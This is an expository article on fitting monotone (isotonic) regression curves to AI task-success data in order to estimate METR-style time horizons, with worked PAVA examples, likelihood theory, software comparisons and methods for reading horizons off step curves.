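# Monotone regression for estimating AI success rates against task length

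## What is a time horizon, and why fit anything but a logistic curve?

Monotone regression is a family of statistical methods for fitting a curve that can move in only one direction. AI evaluators can apply it to records of which tasks an AI model completes and how long each task takes a skilled human. Models tend to succeed less often on longer tasks, and evaluators usually summarize that decline with a single number, the time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times in five.

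The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human professionals on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. They found that the 50% horizon of leading AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. These figures measure task difficulty, though people often misread them as how long an AI model can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of running estimates, AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

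If t is task length in minutes and x = log2 t, then adding one to x doubles the length. The success curve p(x) is the probability that an AI model succeeds on a task drawn at random from those of log-length x, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. METR has used a logistic curve, which has two adjustable parameters. Monotone regression is of interest mainly because the data can do so little to change the shape of a curve with only two parameters.

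### The data behind a horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These take humans between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, called SWAA (software atomic actions), to cover single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies much faster.

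Each task needs one number for its length. Where humans have completed the task, METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times. For example, times of 30 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would give 75. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times are roughly log-normal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale) and because it predicted AI performance better. For 21 HCAST tasks without a human time, researchers estimated one. The fit then treats every length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) relaxes this simplification.

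METR runs each AI model several times on each task, about eight times in the original paper and six in its later procedure. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, METR sets a success threshold that represents human performance. On HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target score the human was trying to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of humans who worked for seven to nine hours.

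Repeated runs of one task have much more similar outcomes than runs of different tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which at the time had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at some length therefore largely reflects which tasks the AI model can do, rather than a 50% chance of success on each task.

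Tasks also resemble each other, and an AI model that can do one task can often do similar ones. METR therefore sorts HCAST and SWAA into task families, such as crossword-building tasks that differ in grid size. To stop large families from dominating, Kwa and colleagues weight each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine then has a total weight of 3, compared with 9 if all tasks counted equally and 1 if all families did. The rule matters most for short tasks, because the 66 SWAA tasks fall into only five families and so have a total weight of at most about 18.

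### The logistic fit

METR fits a separate curve for each AI model:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(m − x)))

The parameter m sets the position of the curve. At x = m the exponent is zero and p is one half, so the 50% horizon is h = 2^m minutes. The parameter b sets the steepness. Rearranged, the formula makes the log-odds of success a straight line in x:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b(m − x)

Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, exp(−b), whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. With b = 0.6, the odds fall by about 45% per doubling.

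The 80% horizon follows in two steps. At p = 0.8 the odds are 4 to 1, so b(m − x) = ln 4 and x = m − (ln 4)/b. Converting back to minutes gives

80% horizon = h × 2^(−ln 4 / b)

Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The formula gives a slope b of about 0.69 for a ratio of four and about 0.54 for a ratio of six.

The paper writes the same curve as a logistic function of (log h − log t) · β, without stating the base of the logarithm. If the base is 2, β equals b. If the logarithm is natural, β = b / ln 2, or about 1.44 b, because one doubling of length is ln 2 natural-log units. Anyone reusing a slope from another analysis needs to check the base, since the wrong one considerably changes the computed gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. For example, a true b of 0.6 puts the 80% horizon at one fifth of the 50% horizon, but mistaking the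 equivalent natural-log β of 0.87 for b would put it at one third.

The fitting procedure is weighted logistic regression with a small amount of regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. In March 2026, METR corrected a regularisation mistake that had affected its published measurements.

### Two parameters, many horizons

The fitted values of h and b determine every other horizon. The curve is symmetric about its midpoint on the log scale, so the 20% horizon lies as many doublings above h as the 80% horizon lies below it. An AI model with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes must therefore have a 20% horizon of ten hours on this curve. The 80% figure depends partly on how the AI model does on tasks it usually fails, so it isn't a separate measurement of reliability on easier work.

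This can produce an odd result. For example, a hypothetical AI model is tested on equal numbers of tasks at five lengths, and the curve is fitted with equal weights and no regularisation. A later version improves only on the longest tasks.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 4 minutes | 90% | 90% |
| Success at 16 minutes | 75% | 75% |
| Success at 64 minutes | 50% | 50% |
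| Success at 256 minutes | 25% | 25% |
| Success at 1,024 minutes | 10% | 25% |
| 50% horizon, logistic fit | 64 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 80% horizon, logistic fit | 11.1 minutes | 9.0 minutes |

The earlier version's results lie exactly on a logistic curve with b = 0.55. The best-fitting logistic curve for the later version has b = 0.43. The later version does at least as well at every length, yet its 80% horizon on the fitted curve is nearly a fifth shorter. A straight line between the observed rates at 4 and 16 minutes would put the 80% horizon at about 10 minutes for both versions.

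This happens because an unpenalised logistic curve must reproduce both the total number of successes and the sum of x over those successes. Extra successes at 1,024 minutes raise both totals, so the fitted curve moves to the right and flattens. The flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, in this example 13% at four minutes against an observed 10%. Stray failures on easy tasks can also flatten the curve and shift the horizons read from it.

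A straight line in the log-odds also implies that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. Kwa and colleagues called their logistic fits fairly good but noted a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks, all under a minute, and the HCAST tasks above a minute. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The fitted spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. If the spline is right, an AI model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

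### Why METR kept the logistic curve

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, conceded much of this in a METR note of January 2026. He wrote that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizon, and that better results on tasks near the 20% horizon can lower the 80% horizon. His preferred replacement for the logistic curve was a spline "with logit link and monotonicity constraint". This models the log-odds of success as a flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer. The logistic fit is the special case in which that curve is a straight line. The logit link keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1.

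Kwa gave four reasons for not having done it:

- The 80% horizon had been an afterthought, a check on whether the trend held at another success level.
- METR wanted methods that people could easily understand.
- The suite had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.
- Anything more elaborate would take longer to run, and reproducing the full analysis already takes something like 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for confidence intervals.

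The first reason is weaker now that METR's page of running estimates gives the 80% horizon alongside the 50% one. The fourth applies more to splines than to isotonic regression, the simplest monotone fit, which needs only averages of neighbouring points. The shortage of tasks is the most serious reason. A more flexible curve must be fitted to the same few tasks, and where those are sparse, its shape will depend on which ones METR happened to include. Kwa did recommend a monotone spline to anyone who wants horizons at higher success rates and has a large enough benchmark. The size needed depends on the success rate, and for a 99% horizon he estimated about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. A suite of a few hundred tasks in total is much too small for that, whatever curve the evaluator fits.

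### Assuming only that success does not rise

Monotone regression keeps only one property of the logistic curve. An AI model's chance of success never goes up as tasks get longer, so p(x1) ≥ p(x2) whenever x1 < x2. The curve may drop steeply in one place and stay level in another, and its two halves need not mirror each other. Isotonic regression assumes only monotonicity and returns the non-increasing curve closest to the data in weighted least squares, while a monotone spline must also be smooth. The assumption has some support, because Kwa and colleagues found that the success rate on a task, averaged over AI models, fell roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of about 0.8. A single AI model's curve could still be flat or even rise in places. Because monotone regression assumes less, it can't extend the curve past the longest tasks in the suite, where a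 logistic fit still produces an estimate.

### From Time Horizon 1.1 to the update of November 2026

Most published reanalyses use data from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the suite to 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. METR also moved its testing from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It still fitted one logistic curve per AI model and read the time horizon from the curve at a 50% or 80% success rate.

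Individual horizons still changed considerably. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, with a small part due to the new software. For AI models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time shortened from 165 days to 131. These shifts are useful for judging the effect of any proposed change of curve, because they show how much horizons can change with different tasks and runs while the curve stays logistic.

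By spring the task suite was becoming too easy for the leading AI models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and called the benchmark nearly saturated. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The choice of curve matters more in that range because few tasks are longer than the 50% horizon, so the estimate depends more on the curve's assumed shape.

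On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with much longer estimated human times than before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but AI models did worse where the work called for judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. If open-ended tasks like this one enter the same fit as long coding tasks, human time may become a poorer guide to how hard a task is for an AI model.

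METR fitted a two-parameter logistic curve for its original estimates and for Time Horizon 1.1, but it is unclear whether it still does so in the update. The update's appendices include "Time Horizon Diagnostics" and "MCI Modelling Method", and these titles don't show which curve produced the new horizons.

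## How does isotonic regression compute a falling curve?

Isotonic regression computes a falling curve by solving a constrained least-squares problem. *Isotone Optimization in R* (De Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, 2009) uses "isotonic" only for rising fits and "antitonic" for falling ones, but most writers use "isotonic" for both.

Suppose the tasks have n different lengths, ordered from shortest to longest. Let yᵢ be the observed success rate at the i-th length, wᵢ the weight the evaluator gives it, and fᵢ the fitted rate. Isotonic regression chooses the fitted rates that minimise

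w₁(y₁ − f₁)² + w₂(y₂ − f₂)² + … + wₙ(yₙ − fₙ)²

subject to f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … ≥ fₙ.

Without the constraint that the curve never rises, the fitted rates would equal the observed rates. They are also equal if the observed rates already fall as tasks get longer, so the method changes the rates only where success rises with task length.

The evaluator has nothing else to set. As *Causal isotonic regression* (2018) points out, the method needs no bandwidth or other tuning parameter, and stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis doesn't affect the fit. Minutes and log-minutes therefore give the same fitted rates, whereas a logistic curve in minutes is a different curve from one in log-minutes. It also follows that an error in a task's human time changes the fitted rates only if it moves the task level with or past another one. (The error can still shift the horizon, which the evaluator reads in minutes.)

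### Pooling adjacent violators

The standard way to find the fit is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAVA). It starts with each length as its own block and moves from the shortest to the longest. When the next block has a higher rate than the current one, the pair violates the required order, so PAVA merges them into one block at their weighted mean. If the merged block is higher than the one before it, PAVA merges those two as well. It keeps checking backwards until the order is right, then moves on to the next length.

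A hypothetical AI model has results at eight task lengths, all weighted equally. Its success rate rises between 15 and 60 minutes and again between 120 and 240 minutes.

| Task length (minutes) | Observed rate | After first pooling | After second pooling | After third pooling (the fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
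| 30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| 120 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.425 |
| 240 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| 480 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first three rates fall, so PAVA leaves them unchanged. At 30 minutes, the rate of 0.70 is higher than the previous 0.60, so PAVA pools the two into a block at 0.65. The block before that is at 0.90, so the order holds. At 60 minutes, the rate of 0.75 is higher than 0.65, so PAVA pools again. The existing block contains two lengths and counts double, which gives (2 × 0.65 + 0.75)/3 = 0.683. A plain average of 0.65 and 0.75 would wrongly give 0.70. The rate of 0.40 at 120 minutes is lower, so it starts a new block, but the rate of 0.45 at 240 minutes is higher than 0.40, so PAVA pools the two at 0.425. The last rate, 0.10, is lower, so it stays separate.

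Backward pooling would have happened in this example if the AI model had succeeded on every run at 240 minutes. The pair at 120 and 240 minutes would then have averaged 0.70, higher than the preceding block's 0.683, so PAVA would have merged all five lengths from 15 to 240 minutes into one block at 0.69.

The fit's total squared error is about 0.013. A cruder method would lower each rate to the lowest one seen so far, giving 0.60 three times and 0.40 twice. That curve never rises either, but its squared error is 0.035, and the method corrects unexpectedly good results but never unexpectedly bad ones. PAVA averages the rates in a block, so good and bad results offset each other.

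### Why pooling gives the best fit

Pooling two neighbouring lengths that violate the order is justified because the best fit must give them equal rates. Suppose yₖ is lower than yₖ₊₁, but the best fit puts fₖ strictly above fₖ₊₁. Then either fₖ is higher than yₖ or fₖ₊₁ is lower than yₖ₊₁, because otherwise fₖ would be lower than fₖ₊₁. In the first case, lowering fₖ slightly would reduce the error, and in the second, raising fₖ₊₁ slightly would. Both changes keep the curve falling, so the original fit could not have been the best.

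Once two lengths share a value c, their combined error is

(wₖ + wₖ₊₁)(ȳ − c)² + a constant

where ȳ is their weighted mean. This has the same form as the error of a single length with rate ȳ and weight wₖ + wₖ₊₁. Pooling thus turns a problem with n lengths into the same problem with n − 1, and the argument applies again. When no violations remain, the block means themselves are the best possible values and already satisfy the constraint. The order of the poolings makes no difference to the result. Van Eeden (1957), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Partially or Completely Ordered Parameters. I*, proved a more general version: if the best fit without one of the order restrictions breaks that restriction, then the best fit with it makes the two values equal.

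Only one set of fitted rates minimizes the squared error. Guntuboyina and Sen (2017), in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*, explain this geometrically. The observed rates are a point in n-dimensional space, the falling sequences form a closed convex region, and such a region has exactly one point nearest to any given point. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) gives a theorem that the whole fitted step function is unique, but that depends on a convention for drawing the steps. The squared error depends only on the values at the observed lengths, so any falling curve through those values fits equally well, and the choice of curve can change the horizon.

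PAVA is also fast. Each pooling removes one block, so there are at most n − 1 poolings, and each unsuccessful backward check ends with a move forward. PAVA therefore takes time proportional to n, after sorting the tasks by length, which takes time proportional to n log n. PAVA is this fast only if the program stores each block as a running sum and weight. Busing (2022), in *Monotone Regression*, compared 15 implementations after translating them into C where necessary. Every program that rewrote the full list of fitted values after each pooling took time proportional to n².

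### Averages and slopes

The fit also has an explicit formula, which is unusual for a method that assumes so little. Guntuboyina and Sen give it for a rising fit. The version for a falling fit is

fⱼ = min over u ≤ j of [ max over v ≥ j of the weighted mean of yᵤ, …, yᵥ ]

The fitted rate at 30 minutes depends on the average success rate over each range of task lengths that starts at 30 minutes or less and ends at 30 minutes or more. Each starting length has a highest average across its possible end points, and the fitted rate is the lowest of these highest averages.

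| Stretch starts at | End point with the highest average | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 minutes | 0.800 |
| 4 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.738 |
| 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.683 |
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.725 |

The lowest is 0.683, the same value PAVA produces, and it comes from the block from 15 to 60 minutes. Nobody would compute a whole fit this way, but the formula makes some properties of the method easy to prove.

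Better results can never lower the fitted curve. If one observed rate goes up and the weights stay the same, no average in the formula goes down, so no fitted rate does either. The logistic fit lacks this property. In the earlier example, an AI model that improved only on 1,024-minute tasks got a shorter 80% horizon. The observed rates in that example never rise with length, so the isotonic fit reproduces them, and the fitted rates at the four shorter lengths are the same before and after the improvement.

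At the shortest length, the formula has only one possible starting point, so the fitted rate is the highest average of any stretch that begins there and can't be below the observed rate. At the longest length, the fitted rate can't be above the observed rate. Chance variation therefore tends to push the fit up at the shortest length and down at the longest. The longest length matters most for an AI model that can already do most of the suite.

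Running totals give a geometric description of the isotonic fit. The horizontal axis shows cumulative weight and the vertical axis shows the cumulative sum of weight times success rate, both starting from zero. Each point adds the next task length, and the slope leading to it is the observed success rate at that length. If the rates only fall, the points form a concave curve, which gets steadily flatter. Where the rates rise, the curve bends upward. The least concave majorant is the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the points, like a string pulled tight over them, and its slopes are the isotonic fit. *Consistent estimation of distribution functions under increasing concave and convex stochastic ordering* (2021) gives the corresponding result for rising fits, which uses the greatest convex curve under the points.

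| Up to and including | Cumulative sum | Majorant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 minutes | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0 |
| 15 minutes | 2.50 | 2.583 | 0.083 |
| 30 minutes | 3.20 | 3.267 | 0.067 |
| 60 minutes | 3.95 | 3.95 | 0 |
| 120 minutes | 4.35 | 4.375 | 0.025 |
| 240 minutes | 4.80 | 4.80 | 0 |
| 480 minutes | 4.90 | 4.90 | 0 |

Between 4 and 60 minutes, the string runs straight from 1.90 to 3.95. It rises 2.05 over three task lengths, or 0.683 per length. A block ends wherever the string touches a point and changes slope.

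The gaps are the Lagrange multipliers of the problem, which measure how strongly each constraint fₖ ≥ fₖ₊₁ pulls the fit away from the data. A falling fit is the best one exactly when no gap is negative, the final gap is zero, and the gap is zero wherever the fit steps down. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum under inequality constraints. According to *Proximal Operators of Sorted Nonconvex Penalties* (2025), the usual proof that PAVA is correct shows that these conditions hold when the algorithm stops.

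### Why least squares is also maximum likelihood

Squared error may look like an odd choice for pass/fail data. The usual criterion is the likelihood, the probability of the observed results under the fitted curve, and logistic regression maximises it. With aᵢ successes in Nᵢ independent runs at the i-th length, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant, the sum over all lengths of

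aᵢ ln fᵢ + (Nᵢ − aᵢ) ln(1 − fᵢ)

Least squares and maximum likelihood give the same falling curve if each length's weight is its number of runs. The proof that pooling works used only two facts about squared error. The error at each length grows as the fitted rate moves away from the observed rate in either direction, and the best common value for a group of lengths is their weighted mean. Both facts have counterparts for the likelihood. Each term above is highest at fᵢ = aᵢ/Nᵢ and decreases on both sides, and the best common value for a group is its total successes divided by its total runs. PAVA therefore makes the same moves under either criterion. For example, if an AI model succeeds on 3 of 5 runs at 15 minutes and 14 of 20 at 30 minutes, PAVA pools the two lengths at a rate of 17/25, or 0.68.

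Van Eeden (1957), in *A Least Squares Inequality for Maximum Likelihood Estimates of Ordered Parameters*, proved the equivalence for pass/fail data and for several other distributions, including the normal when the ratios of the variances are known. She also showed that it fails when the observations are spread evenly between zero and an unknown upper limit. The best common limit for a group is then its largest observation, which no choice of weights can turn into a weighted mean.

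A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Squared error and log-likelihood are both examples. For pass/fail data, Brümmer and du Preez (2013) showed in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* that PAVA's answer is optimal under every regular proper scoring rule at once, so an evaluator who uses isotonic regression doesn't have to justify choosing one of them.

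METR's method fits a logistic curve, and every falling logistic curve also satisfies the isotonic constraint. With the same weights, the isotonic fit must therefore match the data at least as well as the logistic curve, by likelihood or by squared error. This means a closer match to the tasks used in fitting isn't evidence that the logistic shape is wrong, and only tasks left out of the fit can provide such evidence.

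The likelihood above treats all runs as independent, but repeated runs of one task tend to have the same outcome. The fitted curve is still the closest falling curve to the observed rates. Ignoring the dependence mainly makes the results look more precise than they are.

The fitted rate is often exactly 1 or 0 at the ends of the curve, which implies that failure or success there is impossible. An evaluator who wants to keep the rates between, say, 0.01 and 0.99 can take the ordinary isotonic fit and move any value outside those bounds to the nearer bound. *Single-index mixture cure model under monotonicity constraints* (2022) uses the fact that this gives the best fit within the bounds.

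### Ties and family weights

Real task suites contain tasks of equal length. Ties are especially likely among estimated lengths, because people tend to estimate in round numbers. De Leeuw and colleagues describe three treatments:

- The primary method lets tied observations have different fitted values, as long as these follow the order of the observed values.
- The secondary method gives all tied observations the same fitted value.
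- The tertiary method requires only that the averages of the tied groups follow the order.

A success curve has one value at each length, so the secondary method is the right one here. If an AI model succeeds on every run of one 30-minute task and on 40% of its runs of another, the curve at 30 minutes should start from their average of 0.70. The primary method would instead treat the task with the better results as slightly shorter, and so count the difference between the two tasks as part of the decline with length. The error would be largest if the evaluator entered each run separately, because successes and failures on a single task could then get different fitted rates. Under the secondary method, separate runs and task averages give the same fit, provided that each average carries the total weight of its runs.

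Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, uses the secondary method. Before fitting the curve, it replaces all observations at the same length with their weighted average (source code in Debian's *_isotonic.pyx*).

Family weights affect the curve by changing the block means. If the 15-minute result in the example came from one task in a family of nine, METR's rule would give that result a weight of one third. With all the other results still at a weight of 1, the mean of the block from 15 to 60 minutes would be 0.707 instead of 0.683.

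Weights can also change where the blocks end. If the rate at 60 minutes were 0.66, PAVA with equal weights would pool it with the pair before it, because that pair averages only 0.65. With the smaller weight on the 15-minute task, the pair averages 0.675, so the 60-minute result stays separate. With family weights, PAVA maximises a weighted likelihood, and the equivalence with least squares still holds.

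Each task affects the fitted curve only at nearby lengths. If the success rate at one minute were 0.80 instead of 1.00, PAVA would pool the two shortest lengths at 0.85, and every fitted rate from 15 minutes onwards would stay the same. In a logistic fit, the same failures would tilt the whole curve. The weight METR gives to its many very short tasks therefore matters much less for a 50% horizon read from an isotonic fit, unless the AI model is so weak that its horizon is close to the length of those tasks.

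### Origins and software

The first published version of PAVA dealt with almost exactly this problem. *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information* (Ayer, Brunk and colleagues, 1955) considers a series of pass/fail trials in which the probability of success can only fall from one group to the next. It gives the pooling procedure and shows that pooling produces the maximum-likelihood estimates. Its examples come from tests of biological potency and from work on proximity fuzes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimates of Monotone Parameters* (Brunk, 1955) covers a broader class of distributions that includes the binomial, normal and Poisson.

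Constance van Eeden was working on the problem independently in Amsterdam. De Leeuw and colleagues consider her treatment the most general of the early ones. They report that at her doctoral ceremony in 1958, her supervisor, David van Dantzig, observed that an American professor's publication had appeared just before she reached the final version of her result. Barlow, Bartholomew, Bremner and Brunk collected the theory in *Statistical Inference under Order Restrictions* (1972), as did Robertson, Wright and Dykstra in *Order Restricted Statistical Inference* (1988).

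Scikit-learn's *Isotonic regression* page describes the weighted least-squares problem given above for a rising curve. A user with only a rising fit can apply it to failure rates and subtract the result from one to get a falling success curve. The R package *isotone* (Mair, De Leeuw and Hornik, 2025), which had a new release in May 2025, supports weights and all three treatments of ties. R's built-in function, isoreg, doesn't accept weights, so it can't apply METR's family weighting.

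Busing's program, monotone, speeds up PAVA by changing the order of its checks. After pooling a pair, it checks whether the next values also belong in the block before it checks the preceding ones. In a test with 100,000 values, monotone took 1.1 milliseconds, scikit-learn's routine took 1.4 milliseconds, and isoreg took 2.8 seconds. A Fortran program that Joseph Kruskal published in 1964 took only 4.2 milliseconds after translation.

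These differences hardly matter for a suite of 228 tasks. At the speeds Busing measured for 1,000 values, the 300,000 or so fits in METR's full analysis would take about three seconds with monotone and a minute and a half with isoreg. Kwa's concern about computing time is therefore not a reason to avoid isotonic regression.

### Variants

Pooling also works for many other measures of error if the user replaces the weighted mean with the value that best fits a block under the new measure. For absolute error, that value is the weighted median, which may not be unique. *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem* (2019) deals with cases where a range of values fits a block equally well. Another extension estimates the full distribution of outcomes at each point, and *Accelerating the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm for isotonic distributional regression* (2020) speeds up the calculation.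 This extension could help with tasks scored on a continuous scale, but it adds nothing for pass/fail results, where the success rate already determines the distribution.

An evaluator might also require success to fall with two variables at once, such as task length and a rating of how open-ended the task is. PAVA doesn't solve this directly, because some pairs of tasks, such as a long well-defined task and a short open-ended one, have no required order. Busing's package alternates between the rows and columns of a grid until the fit stops changing, and *Bivariate Isotonic Regression by Dynamic Programming* (2026) develops a different algorithm for grids.

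Nearly-isotonic regression, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2011, penalises rises instead of forbidding them. For a falling curve, it minimises half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the upward steps in the fit. At λ = 0 it returns the observed rates. Once λ reaches the largest gap between the majorant and the cumulative sums, about 0.083 in the eight-length example, it returns the isotonic fit. At λ = 0.03 the small rise between 120 and 240 minutes is gone, while the larger one between 15 and 60 minutes is smaller but remains.

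## How is a horizon read off a curve made of steps?

The evaluator reads a horizon by finding the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate, such as 50%. A falling logistic curve passes through every rate between 0 and 1 exactly once, so it always gives one horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian get a unique horizon for other curves by assuming that the true success curve falls strictly, with no level stretches. An isotonic fit consists of level blocks separated by drops, so it can skip 50% or stay at exactly 50% over a range of lengths.

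In the eight-length example, the fitted rate is 0.683 at 60 minutes and 0.425 at 120 minutes. Any falling curve through those two values fits the data equally well, so the 50% horizon can lie anywhere between 60 and 120 minutes. The 80% horizon is less certain. The fitted rate is 0.90 at 4 minutes and 0.683 at 15 minutes, so the horizon can lie anywhere between those lengths, a nearly fourfold range. An evaluator could report these ranges. A cautious convention is to report the longest tested length at which the fitted rate is at least the chosen level, which is 60 minutes for the 50% horizon and 4 minutes for the 80% horizon.

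Level stretches cause a different problem. If the observed rate at 240 minutes were 0.60 instead of 0.45, PAVA would pool the results at 120 and 240 minutes at exactly 0.50, and every length between them would count as a 50% horizon. Small changes in the data could then move the horizon a long way. With a rate of 0.59 at 240 minutes, the pooled rate is 0.495 and the horizon lies between 60 and 120 minutes. With a rate of 0.61, the pooled rate is 0.505 and the horizon lies between 240 and 480 minutes. One more success in 50 runs would make this difference, and the horizon under the cautious convention would rise from 60 minutes to 240.

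For a suite of 228 tasks, the second problem is probably more serious. Neighbouring task lengths are often close together, so a drop between two of them usually leaves only a narrow range for the horizon. But the blocks can be long, and a few results can decide whether a whole block is above or below 50%.

### Interpolation and centred isotonic regression

The same problem arises in dose-finding trials. Researchers give a drug at several doses, record whether each subject responds, and estimate the dose at which half the subjects would respond. The response rate should rise with the dose, much as an AI model's failure rate should rise with task length. Trials often have only a handful of doses and a few dozen subjects, so isotonic regression tends to produce a few large steps.

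Stylianou and Flournoy proposed in 2002 to join the fitted values with straight lines. In the example, the fitted success rate falls from 0.683 at 60 minutes to 0.425 at 120 minutes, and 0.5 is 71% of the way down. Going 71% of the way from 60 to 120 minutes on a log scale gives a 50% horizon of 98 minutes. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 7.4 minutes.

Interpolation assumes that the curve is straight between tested lengths, and a curve that is straight in log time isn't straight in minutes. The horizon therefore depends on which scale the evaluator uses, although the fitted rates don't. Interpolating in minutes would give 103 and 9.1 minutes instead.

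Interpolation also leaves the blocks flat, so it doesn't prevent large jumps in the horizon. When the rate at 240 minutes goes from 0.59 to 0.61, the interpolated 50% horizon more than doubles, from 118 minutes to 242.

In *Centered Isotonic Regression*, Oron and Flournoy (2017) proposed a modification that removes most level stretches. They replace each block with a single point and join the points with straight lines. Each point's height is the block's usual weighted mean, and its horizontal position is the mean of the task lengths in the block, with the same weights.

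In the example, the lengths 15, 30 and 60 minutes become one point at 30 minutes, their mean on the log scale, and 120 and 240 minutes become one at about 170 minutes. The line between these two points crosses 50% at 103 minutes. The line from the point at 4 minutes to the point at 30 minutes crosses 80% at 10.1 minutes.

Centred isotonic regression also merges neighbouring lengths with equal observed rates, unless the rates are all 0 or all 1. If a merged block includes the shortest or longest length, the method adds a flat segment to cover the rest of the tested range. Everywhere else the curve strictly decreases, so it crosses each success rate between its highest and lowest fitted values exactly once.

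The argument for the method starts with how violations arise. Suppose an AI model's true success rate is higher at 15 minutes than at 30, but its observed rate is lower. This typically happens when the 15-minute result is too low by chance, the 30-minute result is too high, or both. Isotonic regression corrects only part of this error, because it makes the two estimates equal when the true rates differ.

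Weighting each rate by the inverse of its variance, which is n/(p(1 − p)) for n independent runs with true success rate p, gives a mean that avoids this bias. The mean's random error is then uncorrelated with the difference between the observed rates, so learning that they are in the wrong order doesn't change its expected value. The method keeps this mean and places it at the mean length, computed with the same weights.

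PAVA weights results by n alone. This is almost right near 50%, where p(1 − p) hardly changes, but less accurate at high success rates. With equal numbers of runs, a result with a true rate of 0.9 should have about 2.3 times the weight of one with a true rate of 0.7. The usual weights therefore tend to make the curve slightly too high near 100%, which would lengthen a horizon at a high success level. Oron and Flournoy tried estimating better weights from an initial fit. This removed up to a third of the bias but reduced the overall error by at most about 2%, so they kept the simpler weights.

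Centred isotonic regression averages the lengths in each block, so the choice of scale affects it more than it affects interpolation. In plain minutes, the example's horizons would be 138 and 18 minutes instead of 103 and 10. Log time is the natural choice for task lengths that range from seconds to days, but an evaluator should say which scale a horizon uses.

### Smoothing first

Another approach smooths the observed rates before it makes the curve fall. Dette, Neumeyer and Pilz applied it to dose-finding in *A note on nonparametric estimation of the effective dose in quantal bioassay* (2005), where "quantal" means that each subject either responds or doesn't. For task lengths, the method works in two stages:

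- A smoother replaces each observed rate with a weighted average of the rates at nearby lengths. The resulting curve may still rise in places.
- For a given success level, the method measures how much of the log-time axis has a smoothed rate at or above that level. Adding this amount to the shortest log-length gives the horizon.

The second stage gives the horizon directly, without first computing a falling curve. With x₀ as the shortest log-length, x₁ as the longest and s(x) as the smoothed rate, the log of the horizon at level q is

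x₀ + the total length of all parts of [x₀, x₁] where s(x) ≥ q

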